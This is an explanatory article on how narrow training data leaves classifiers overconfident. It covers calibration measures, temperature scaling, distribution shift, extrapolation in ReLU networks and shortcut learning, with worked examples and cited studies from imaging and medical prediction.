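# Narrow and Broad Training Data: Effects on Confidence and Reliability

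## What narrow, broad, confident and reliable mean

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new inputs into categories. Most classifiers today also attach a probability to each answer, such as a 93% chance that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and people use it to decide which answers to act on and which to check. The same training produces both the answer and the probability. When a classifier is given inputs unlike its training examples, its accuracy can fall sharply while the probabilities stay high.

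Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured this with photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, to sort pictures into 25 broad categories such as dog, bird, big cat and fungus. The training pictures showed 383 specific kinds within those categories. On new pictures of the same 383 kinds, the network was right 91.0% of the time, and its average confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer) was 93.4%. On pictures of other kinds from the same 25 categories, accuracy fell to 60.7%, but average confidence fell only to 82.3%. The results were worst for big cats. The training set had three kinds of big cat, and the network correctly labelled 96.0% of new pictures of those three but 5.3% of pictures of other big cats. For dogs, with 117 kinds in training, the two figures were 98.7% and 96.0%.

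People use "narrow" for at least four different shortages in training data. How often narrow data leaves a model more confident than its accuracy warrants depends a good deal on the kind of shortage, as does when broader data fixes the problem and when it does harm.

### Four kinds of narrowness

Training data can be narrow in several ways, most plainly by having few examples. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 279 patients. All the patients came from one hospital in Vellore, India, so the data were also narrow in source. A source can be a hospital, region, camera, author, or anything else that gives the data it produces distinctive features. Data can also cover a small range of inputs, as with the three kinds of big cat, or serve only one task,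 such as detecting kidney disease.

These shortages coincide in the kidney records, but they often occur separately. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 191,027 chest X-rays. That is a large number of examples, but they all came from one hospital system, and more scans from there would not have added a second source. Similarly, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used 169,758 mammograms from one model of scanner for training and images from several other models for testing.

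The effects of having few examples and having a small range of inputs are harder to separate. Su and colleagues' training set had more kinds of dog than big cat, and with roughly 1,300 pictures per kind, it also had more pictures of dogs. The researchers therefore ran another experiment that varied the number of kinds per category but kept the number of pictures per category fixed. Increasing the number of kinds from one to four raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds from 26.1% to 45.8%. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 30.6 percentage points worse on unfamiliar kinds than on familiar ones with one kind per category, and 22.6 points worse with four. More variety thus helped even without more pictures, but a 22.6-point difference is still large, and the experiment did not test more than four kinds.

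Training data for a single task can be broad in other respects. Su and colleagues also trained a network on about 171,000 pictures of 3,427 species to identify which of 25 biological orders an organism belongs to. Developers train foundation models, by contrast, on vast general collections of data and then adapt them to many tasks. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe breadth as the defining promise of such models for satellite imagery, with one network meant to serve many sensors, regions and imaging conditions.

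### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. These scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here zₖ is the score for answer k, and K is the number of possible answers. Suppose a network scores a picture 4 for big cat, 2 for dog and 1 for bear. The softmax turns these scores into 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and the network's confidence is the largest, 84.4%.

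The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so 104, 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities. They also have to add up to 100% over the answers on the list, so even for a picture of a teapot, the full 100% is divided among big cat, dog and bear. The formula includes no measure of whether the input resembles the training data.

Language models apply the same function to their whole vocabulary to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which gives "confidence" a second meaning. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns the probabilities of words, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether the model's answers to questions are right.

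### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, to take the illustration in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1:

P(the answer is correct, given confidence p) = p

No finite test has enough predictions at every exact value of p to check this. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

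ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N the number overall. The binning matters. Imagine 500 predictions with confidence 1.00 and 500 with confidence 0.80, with 450 right in each half. Average confidence is 0.90 and so is accuracy, which looks perfect. The ECE is 0.10, because one half is overconfident by that much and the other underconfident.

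Roschewitz and colleagues note that the measure can change with the choice of bins and is unstable on small test sets. The choice of bins could especially affect Su and colleagues' results, because 80% of their network's predictions on familiar kinds fell in the top bin. They recomputed everything with bins holding equal numbers of predictions, and the gaps between familiar and unfamiliar kinds changed by at most 0.7 points.

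A model can have a low ECE and still make confident mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 for collapsed lungs on another hospital's X-rays, its ECE was only 0.022, yet its average confidence on the images it got wrong was 0.833. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 17% of the answers it gives with 83% confidence, and in a yes-or-no task the confidence in the chosen answer can't fall below 50%. High confidence on errors is dangerous for patients, but showing that it is miscalibration also requires counting the correct answers given with the same confidence.

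The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 therefore scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. (Some researchers sum over every possible answer, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question.) A lower score can reflect better calibration or a better ability to tell cases apart, and the score alone doesn't show which. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends measuring the two separately for that reason.

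Discrimination is the statistical term for the ability to tell cases apart. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged but ruin calibration. In detecting collapsed lungs, Zhang and colleagues' DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 0.935 on images from the hospital that supplied its training images and 0.810 on images from another hospital. Their ResNet-50 fell from 0.914 to 0.836. The DenseNet-121 therefore ranked above the ResNet-50 at the first hospital and below it at the second, although the first hospital's test had only 202 images, so the ranking there is uncertain.

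Calibration is of little use without discrimination. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a predictor can be calibrated simply by giving the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome, for every input. Eniolade's outside test used 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom had kidney disease. A rule that assigned each patient a risk of 23.7% would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, but no doctor could use it to identify the 23 who were ill. Eniolade's five models had all reached an AUROC of 1.00 on held-back patients from Vellore, with an ECE of 0.022 or less after recalibration. In Boston their AUROC was 0.48 to 0.58 and their ECE 0.68 to 0.76, so they discriminated about as well as the base-rate rule would have and were much worse calibrated. A model that gave all 97 patients a 100% risk would have an ECE of about 0.76, because 74 of them did not have kidney disease.

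This was a harsh test because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 measurements the models used, and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from Vellore. The size of the collapse is therefore a poor guide to what a better-matched hospital would see. The result still shows why "reliable" has to mean that, on the inputs the model receives in practice, it is both accurate enough to use and calibrated.

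### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair for poor calibration is to divide every raw score by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax: softmax(z/T). With the scores 4, 2 and 1 from before:

| Temperature | Big cat | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| T = 1 (no change) | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| T = 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The order of the answers never changes, so accuracy doesn't either.

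Developers choose T using labelled examples that the model did not train on, called a calibration or validation set. Without changing the network, they find the T that minimises the average of −log(p) over these examples, where p is the probability given to the right answer. This penalty is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so confident mistakes push T upwards. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting only T.

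T is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it has a single best value as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If the model makes none, fitting T pushes it towards zero and every confidence towards 100%. This is fine if the model is never wrong, but the calibration set was probably too small to reveal an error. Having too few examples can therefore harm the calibration as well as the model itself.

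Guo and colleagues also assumed that the calibration examples and the later inputs come from the same population. When they don't, recalibration can make confidence less reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a temperature fitted to examples from the original population raised confidence in wrong answers on inputs from a different one.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Inputs are in-distribution when they come from the same population as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. The difference between the two populations is a distribution shift. Here, x is the input and y is the correct answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes three basic forms of distribution shift.

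In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and answers, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Su and colleagues' unfamiliar animals are another example, because "big cat" is still the correct answer for an unfamiliar kind of big cat. Some covariate shifts lower confidence much more than others. When the researchers degraded pictures of familiar kinds until accuracy fell as much as it had on unfamiliar kinds, average confidence dropped by 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 points for the unfamiliar kinds.

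In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, a disease may be three times as common in a specialist clinic as in a general hospital, though the patients who have it are similar in both places.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between inputs and labels. The inputs may look exactly as before. For example, the same income can count as high in one country and low in another.

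These differences affect which repairs work. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that answers only the requests it can handle with enough certainty. After the share of requests outside its competence rose to 30%, only 75.3% of its answers were right. Reweighting the data to match the new frequencies brought this back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the relation between input and outcome changed but the inputs did not, reweighting by inputs had no shift to correct for, and only freshly labelled examples could help.

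Real shifts often combine several changes. Between Vellore and Boston, the share of patients with kidney disease fell from 62.5% to 23.7%, seven measurements were no longer available, and the definition of the disease changed from a recorded diagnosis to a threshold on estimated kidney function. We can't tell from Eniolade's results how much of the damage each change caused.

### A worked example

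Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 900 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, at least on average. Then the inputs drift, and over the next 1,000 predictions its average confidence is 0.88 but only 650 are right. Accuracy has fallen by 25 percentage points and average confidence by 2, which leaves a gap of 0.88 − 0.65 = 0.23. The ECE must be at least 0.23, because sorting predictions into bins can reveal further mismatches but cannot cancel the overall one.

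These numbers are invented, but gaps of this size do occur. In *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, Tomani and Buettner (2020) trained a standard network that read clean handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. On digits distorted in nine ways, each at ten strengths, its average ECE was 0.243.

In the worked example, someone who knew the model's new accuracy could raise the temperature until average confidence fell to 0.65. This would close the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, but the model would still make 350 mistakes in every 1,000 predictions. Confidence and reliability are separate, so an account of what narrow data does to a model should cover both how often the model is wrong and whether its probabilities reflect that.

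In real data, one model can lose much less accuracy than another on unfamiliar inputs and still give probabilities that are almost as misleading. On Su and colleagues' 3,427 species, the ResNet-50 lost 12.6 points of accuracy on unfamiliar species, compared with 30.3 points on unfamiliar kinds in the 25 everyday categories. Yet its ECE on the unfamiliar species was 19.3%, close to the 21.7% in the everyday categories, and it was already 10.3% on species from the training set. The two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the range of inputs alone.

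## Why small samples and unfamiliar inputs produce extreme probabilities

A model can be badly calibrated even on familiar inputs, as Su and colleagues' species network was. At least two mechanisms push probabilities towards 0% and 100%. The first is exaggeration, in which a model fitted to few examples overstates the patterns in them, even if every later input comes from the same population. The second is extrapolation, in which a model extends a pattern beyond the range of inputs it was fitted to. More examples of the same sort reduce the exaggeration but do little about extrapolation, and can even make it look safer than it is.

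### Ten successes in ten trials

Suppose a treatment works on each of the first ten patients who receive it. The standard method for estimating its success rate, maximum likelihood, chooses the rate that makes the observed results most probable. If the true rate is p, ten successes in a row have probability p¹⁰, which is largest at p = 1, so the estimate is 1.0. A model that used this estimate would be certain that the treatment will work on the eleventh patient. But a treatment that works 90% of the time would also produce ten successes in a row about 35% of the time.

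Maximum likelihood uses only the rate that best explains the results. An alternative is to average over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that explain the results better. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), the probability of another success after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten trials then give 11/12, or 91.7%. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials the formula gives 99.9%, so the choice of method matters little when there are many examples. The uniform prior is also an assumption, and someone who knew that most treatments fail would want a figure below 11/12.

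### Too few examples for the number of features

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each feature of the input, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, by a weight, adds the results into a single score z, and turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid is the softmax for two answers. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 4 gives 98%. Larger weights push the score further from 0, which makes the probabilities more extreme. Statistical software usually fits the weights by maximum likelihood.

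These weights are about right on average when examples far outnumber features. A common rule of thumb is to have five or ten examples per feature, but Sur and Candès (2018) showed in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* that this is too few. In one simulation, they drew 4,000 examples with 800 features from a population that followed the logistic formula exactly, and the fitted weights were about 1.5 times their true values. With ten examples per feature instead of five, the weights were still about 1.17 times their true values. A model with 800 adjustable weights can fit accidents of the sample in addition to the real pattern. This makes the training examples look easier to tell apart than they are, so larger weights raise their likelihood.

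Each weight also contains random error, and so does any score computed from it. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) derived a formula for calibration that accounts for both the inflation and the random error. With Sur and Candès' values, the formula implies that predictions made with 95% confidence would be right about 87% of the time with ten examples per feature, and about 75% of the time with five. These figures assume independent, normally distributed features and one particular signal strength, so real datasets will differ.

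In their main theorem, Bai and colleagues prove that logistic regression with many features, and many more examples than features, is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%. The size of the overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of features divided by the number of examples, so four times as many examples would cut it to about a quarter. This happens even when the form of the model is correct and it has fewer adjustable weights than training examples. Overconfidence therefore doesn't require an excess of weights over examples, which is a common explanation for it in modern models.

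They tested the theory on simulated data with 100 features and 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 or 400 examples. They fitted a model to each of five new datasets at each size. Because they had set the true weights, they could calculate each model's calibration exactly, without a test set. The models were overconfident at all four sizes, more so with fewer examples, and the average results closely matched the theory's predictions. Logistic regression on 25,000 real photographs, with 3,072 features and five categories, was also overconfident.

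*The calibration failure you can predict before training*, a blog post by valeman, reports a similar comparison using Spiegelhalter's Z, a test statistic that falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time if a model is calibrated. Z was −0.63 with 50 features and 20,000 examples, and 19.51 with 200 features and 2,000 examples. The second value is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration but a poor measure of its size, because Z also grows with the number of test cases. The Brier score rose from 0.033 to 0.078, but some of that rise could come from worse discrimination.

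The training data here is narrow because it has too few examples for the number of measurements the model uses. Two thousand patients may be plenty for a model with five measurements and far too few for one with 200. When there are too few patients, the model's probabilities will be too extreme even if the patients come from every hospital in the country.

Overconfidence isn't inevitable, though. Bai and colleagues' theorem covers models fitted without a penalty for large weights (regularisation), and they note that adding one generally reduces the calibration error. They also constructed a substitute for the sigmoid that made a model slightly *under*confident, but only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

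Temperature scaling suits this problem well because the weights are too large by roughly a common factor. In the case with five examples per feature, the right temperature would be about 2.6. This is more than the 1.5 needed to undo the inflation because it also has to allow for random error in the scores. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) reports that temperature scaling also worked well in a theoretical model. Before scaling, miscalibration peaked around the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough freedom to fit all its training examples. Scaling removed the peak and left a calibration error of around 0.1%.

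### When a boundary separates the classes

A blood marker might be above 5 in every sick patient in a sample and below 5 in every healthy one. A model with any positive weight on (marker − 5) would classify all of them correctly, and a larger weight would always fit better because it moves every probability closer to the right answer. The maximum-likelihood weight is therefore infinite, and the model would give every new patient a 100% or 0% probability of being sick, including one whose marker was 5.01.

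Separation needn't reflect a real pattern. If the labels are coin flips and the features are irrelevant, a large sample will almost certainly be separable once there are more than half as many features as examples. A model given 600 irrelevant measurements on each of 1,000 patients could fit 1,000 coin flips perfectly. It would then assign extreme probabilities to new coin flips and be wrong on about half of them. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives the threshold for labels that do depend on the features. That threshold is just as sharp, and the stronger the dependence, the fewer features are needed for separation.

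In practice the weights never become infinite, so the model's confidence depends on when training stops. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the training penalty. The paper proves that on separable data the weights after t steps grow in proportion to log t, so doubling them means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Meanwhile the boundary slowly turns towards the one that leaves the widest margin between the classes.

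This slow turning can improve accuracy on new examples while the probabilities get worse. If a new example lies on the wrong side of the final boundary, its score keeps growing in the wrong direction, and its −log(p) penalty grows with it. Soudry and colleagues used this to explain why longer training can improve classification even as the average penalty on held-out data rises.

Eniolade's kidney disease models may have been close to separation, since their perfect AUROC in Vellore means that some cut-off on each model's score divided the sick from the healthy without error. Extreme probabilities do little harm where nearly all of them are right, but they become harmful when the same model is used at a hospital where its scores no longer distinguish the two groups.

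### Training after the last mistake

Developers usually train neural networks to minimize cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), which they also use to fit a temperature. Even after a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence.

Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence every time. It is right on all its training examples and on 90 of 100 new ones, so it is calibrated on the new ones. Raising its confidence to 99% would cut the training loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training pushes the confidence up. On the new examples, accuracy would stay the same but the loss would rise from 0.325 to 0.470, because the loss on each of the ten mistakes would rise from 2.3 to 4.6.

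In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that partway through training a 110-layer image network, the loss on test images began to rise while the share of wrong answers kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The probabilities became steadily more extreme, and the temperature needed to correct them rose throughout. Stopping when the test loss was lowest would have given better probabilities but more wrong answers.

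Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated. An old five-layer design got 44.9% of the test images wrong, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network got only 27.8% wrong but had an ECE more than three times as high. Increasing weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights during training, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation, and Bai and colleagues' theorem shows that network size can't fully explain poor calibration.

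These results describe networks from 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that in some newer families of image models, calibration worsened so slowly under distribution shift that the drop in accuracy probably mattered more. But the training loss still rewards extreme probabilities, including when developers fine-tune a language model for several passes over a small dataset.

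### Certainty far from the data

Extrapolation can produce extreme probabilities even in a model with a single feature. Suppose the model computes p = σ(2x) and all its training inputs lay between −1 and 1. It gives a probability of 0.88 at x = 1, 0.998 at x = 3, and about 0.999999998 at x = 10. The training data provide no evidence about the relationship beyond x = 1. It might continue, level off or reverse there, and the model would give the same probabilities in all three cases.

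Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a large class of neural networks, have the same defect. These networks alternate weighted sums with the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some answer as close to 100% as you like.

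The proof starts from the fact that each unit in these networks is either on (its sum is positive) or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula plus a constant. The number of patterns is finite, so the space of inputs divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with one such formula. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the straight path from an input x outwards through 2x, 3x and so on must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

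From there on, each answer's raw score changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing score pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to the distance. Because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, the confidence approaches 100%. With two answers and a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence would be 99.3% after 10 units and 99.995% after 20. The exception is when two answers' scores grow at exactly the same rate, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network.

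This argument depends on the range of the training inputs, not the number of examples. Even a network trained on a billion examples would approach certainty on inputs far enough outside their range. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because a temperature of 2 halves the gaps between logits, and an input twice as far out then produces the same confidence.

Other designs behave differently. A radial basis function network computes its scores from the distances between the input and the training examples:

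fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here xₗ is a training example, αₖₗ is its weight for answer k, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and the probabilities nearly uniform. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be for this to happen. With two answers, γ = 1 and weights whose differences add up to 10, both probabilities are within five percentage points of 50% at any distance above 2.2 from the nearest training example. This is a safer default, but it doesn't make the network more accurate on distant inputs. The probabilities would be just as close to uniform if the familiar pattern continued there.

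The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness only runs from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues state that the result doesn't directly apply to images. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports results for a network trained on small photographs from ten categories. Its average confidence was 97.1% on new photographs of the same kinds, 62.5% on pictures of house numbers, and 98.7% on random noise multiplied by 2,000. Of the two unfamiliar inputs, only the noise, which no camera could produce, produced near-certainty. The network's confidence on house numbers was much lower, but 62.5% is still far too high when none of the ten answers can be right.

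Some common components prevent a network's confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network separately for each input, keeps the raw scores within fixed bounds. Batch normalisation doesn't guarantee this, because it bounds the scores on the training set but not necessarily on new inputs. Bounded scores can still allow 99.9% confidence, so layer normalisation alone doesn't make a network suitably unsure.

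### Allowing for uncertainty in the weights

In p = σ(2x), the model treats the weight of 2 as exact. Kristiadi and colleagues studied what happens when a model instead keeps a range of plausible weights and averages its predictions over them, as Bayesian methods do. If the weight has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

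p ≈ σ( μx / √(1 + πs²x²/8) )

With μ = 2 and s = 1, the results are:

| x | Weight exactly 2 | Weight 2 with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.944 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Limit as x grows | 1 | 0.961 |

Uncertainty about the weight makes little difference at x = 1 but matters more as x grows. For large x, the numerator and denominator of the fraction both grow in proportion to x, so the score levels off. The probability has a ceiling because, at very large x, any positive weight gives a probability near 1 and any negative weight gives one near 0, so only the sign of the weight is still uncertain. A normal variable with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 is positive 97.7% of the time, so the exact limit is 97.7%, and the approximation gives a slightly lower value.

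Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence also has a ceiling below 100% in ReLU networks that choose between two answers, even if only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain. In one test, they trained networks to distinguish two easily confused kinds of photograph, then gave them noise multiplied by 100. An ordinary network averaged 96.3% confidence on new photographs and 98.9% on the noise. Temperature scaling lowered these averages to 90.5% and 97.6%, while treating the last layer's weights as uncertain lowered them to 76.4% and 50.6%.

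Some of that caution was misplaced. In the same experiment on two handwritten digits, the Bayesian method lowered average confidence on ordinary test images from 99.9% to 79.4%. Standard networks read clean digits with about 99% accuracy, and the method doesn't change a two-answer classifier's decisions, so the network was probably underconfident on the images it handled best. Kristiadi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because assuming more uncertainty in the weights lowers confidence close to the data as well as far from it.

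Averaging over weights accounts for uncertainty about the weights, but not for doubt about whether the sigmoid formula holds outside the range of the training data. In the one-feature example, suppose thousands more training inputs arrive, all between −1 and 1, and reduce the standard deviation of the weight from 1 to 0.1. The probability at x = 3 then goes back up from 0.944 to 0.997, even though none of the training inputs is above 1. The extra data determine which weight fits best if the formula holds everywhere, but they give no evidence on whether it holds at x = 3.

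### Familiar and unfamiliar photographs

The unfamiliar inputs that users give a classifier are usually ordinary ones of a kind its developers didn't collect, and rarely noise multiplied by 2,000. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2018) tested classifiers on such inputs by splitting image collections so that the training images covered only part of the range. Li and Hoiem split a collection of 15,699 faces by age, training a gender classifier on people aged 18 to 59 and testing it on everyone younger or older. They trained other networks on some breeds of cat and dog and tested them on different breeds, and did the same with kinds of animal within four broad groups.

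| Task | Share of answers wrong, familiar → unfamiliar | ECE, familiar → unfamiliar | Share wrong among answers with at least 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | 2.8% → 14.7% | 0.013 → 0.109 | 0.5% → 6.0% |
| Cat or dog | 1.6% → 9.5% | 0.010 → 0.078 | 0.4% → 5.3% |
| Broad group of animal | 10.4% → 29.1% | 0.048 → 0.187 | 1.3% → 8.7% |

If a model is calibrated, fewer than 1% of the answers it gives with at least 99% confidence should be wrong. The gender classifier met that standard on familiar ages, but on unfamiliar ages its error rate was six times that limit. Its overall accuracy fell from 97.2% to 85.3%, while its average confidence fell only from about 98.5% to 96.2%, assuming it was never underconfident.

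The familiar and unfamiliar faces came from the same collection, so the main change was in the range of inputs. In a fourth task, Li and Hoiem changed the source instead. They trained on one collection of everyday photographs and tested on another that different people had assembled. The ECE rose only from 0.005 to 0.010. They had expected a smaller effect because the two collections closely resemble each other, so the result doesn't show that changing the source is generally harmless.

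Some of the extra mistakes may not come from extrapolation, since children's faces could be harder to classify by gender even for a network trained on thousands of them. But a harder task should also lower confidence, and here confidence fell much too little. Li and Hoiem's explanation is that training constrains a network's probabilities only where there are training examples. This explanation is broader than Hein and colleagues' theorem because it includes networks that are overconfident about unfamiliar faces without approaching certainty, simply by staying about as confident as they are on familiar ones.

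Temperature scaling separated the two mechanisms fairly well. When Li and Hoiem fitted the temperature on familiar faces, the gender classifier's ECE fell by 73% on other familiar faces and by 20% on unfamiliar ones. Averaging ten such networks did better. On unfamiliar faces, it reduced the share of wrong answers among those with at least 99% confidence to 1.0%, but the ECE was still 0.077.

They also tried a temperature that rose with each image's score from a separate novelty detector. When they fitted this adjustment on familiar images alone, the best setting was usually zero, which made the temperature ignore novelty, because those images contained no evidence that novel inputs need less confident predictions. After they added some unfamiliar faces to the fitting data, the adjustment beat both ordinary temperature scaling and the ten-network average fitted on the same mixture.

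## How narrow data hides the difference between a real pattern and a shortcut

A model can fail at a new hospital even if it had plenty of training examples and every measurement at the new hospital falls within its training range. Suppose all the training X-rays come from one hospital, which scans its sickest patients on a machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. In that hospital's data, the mark predicts disease as well as anything in the lungs does. A feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere is called a shortcut. If the shortcut always appears with the real sign of disease in data from one source, no test on that data alone can reveal it.

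### Two rules that fit the same cases

In the invented cases below, a shadow on the lung is the real sign of disease. One rule diagnoses patients by the shadow and the other by the mark.

| Patients | Shadow | Mark | Truth | Shadow rule | Mark rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, 500 patients | yes | yes | ill | ill | ill |
| Training hospital, 500 patients | no | no | healthy | healthy | healthy |
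| New hospital, patient A | yes | no | ill | ill | healthy |
| New hospital, patient B | no | yes | healthy | healthy | ill |

Both rules are right about all 1,000 training patients. They would also be right about held-back patients from the same hospital, because the shadow and the mark go together there too. A million more such patients wouldn't help, because only a patient with one feature and not the other can show which rule is correct.

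Checking calibration doesn't help either. Suppose the disease is slightly less predictable, so that 98.2% of patients with both features are ill, and 1.8% of patients with neither. Count each feature as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and fit a logistic regression:

p = σ(a × shadow + b × mark)

The shadow and the mark always have equal values in training, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, a + b, which is 4. The weights could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4, and the model would be perfectly calibrated at this hospital in each case. For a new patient with a shadow but no mark, these weights give disease probabilities of 98.2%, 50% and 1.8%, respectively.

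The learned weights can depend on details with no medical meaning. If the mark and the shadow register equally strongly, gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero would end at 2 and 2. But suppose the mark is crisp enough to register three times as strongly as the shadow. Its weight then grows three times as fast and multiplies a number three times as large, so the mark contributes nine times as much to the score (3.6 against 0.4). The patient with a shadow and no mark now gets a 3.9% probability of disease, so the model is 96% confident that someone who is probably ill is healthy. This happens even though each feature is within its training range, because the combination is new.

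### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. They unintentionally made any systematic difference between the collections also separate the infected from the uninfected. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. They rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind to see what networks learned from it.

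One study trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. The images of uninfected patients came mainly from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital. The images of infected patients came from a collection of 408, 312 of them showing COVID-19, that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. On held-back images from the same collections, the networks had an average AUROC of 0.992. Those images were held back at random, which preserved every difference between the collections, so a network that relied on those differences would still score well. On X-rays from Valencia in Spain, the AUROC was 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the networks had lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

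DeGrave and colleagues expected data from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, so they also trained networks on the Valencian images. These networks had an AUROC of 0.995 on held-back Valencian images but 0.70 on the first dataset. Although the Valencian images all came from one region, the uninfected patients came from one hospital and the infected patients from several, and the two groups' images covered different periods.

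Poor results elsewhere don't prove that a network used a shortcut, so the researchers tested other explanations. Simpler models also did much worse on outside images. So did networks trained on Valencian data in which an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. A change in the meaning of the label is therefore an unlikely explanation.

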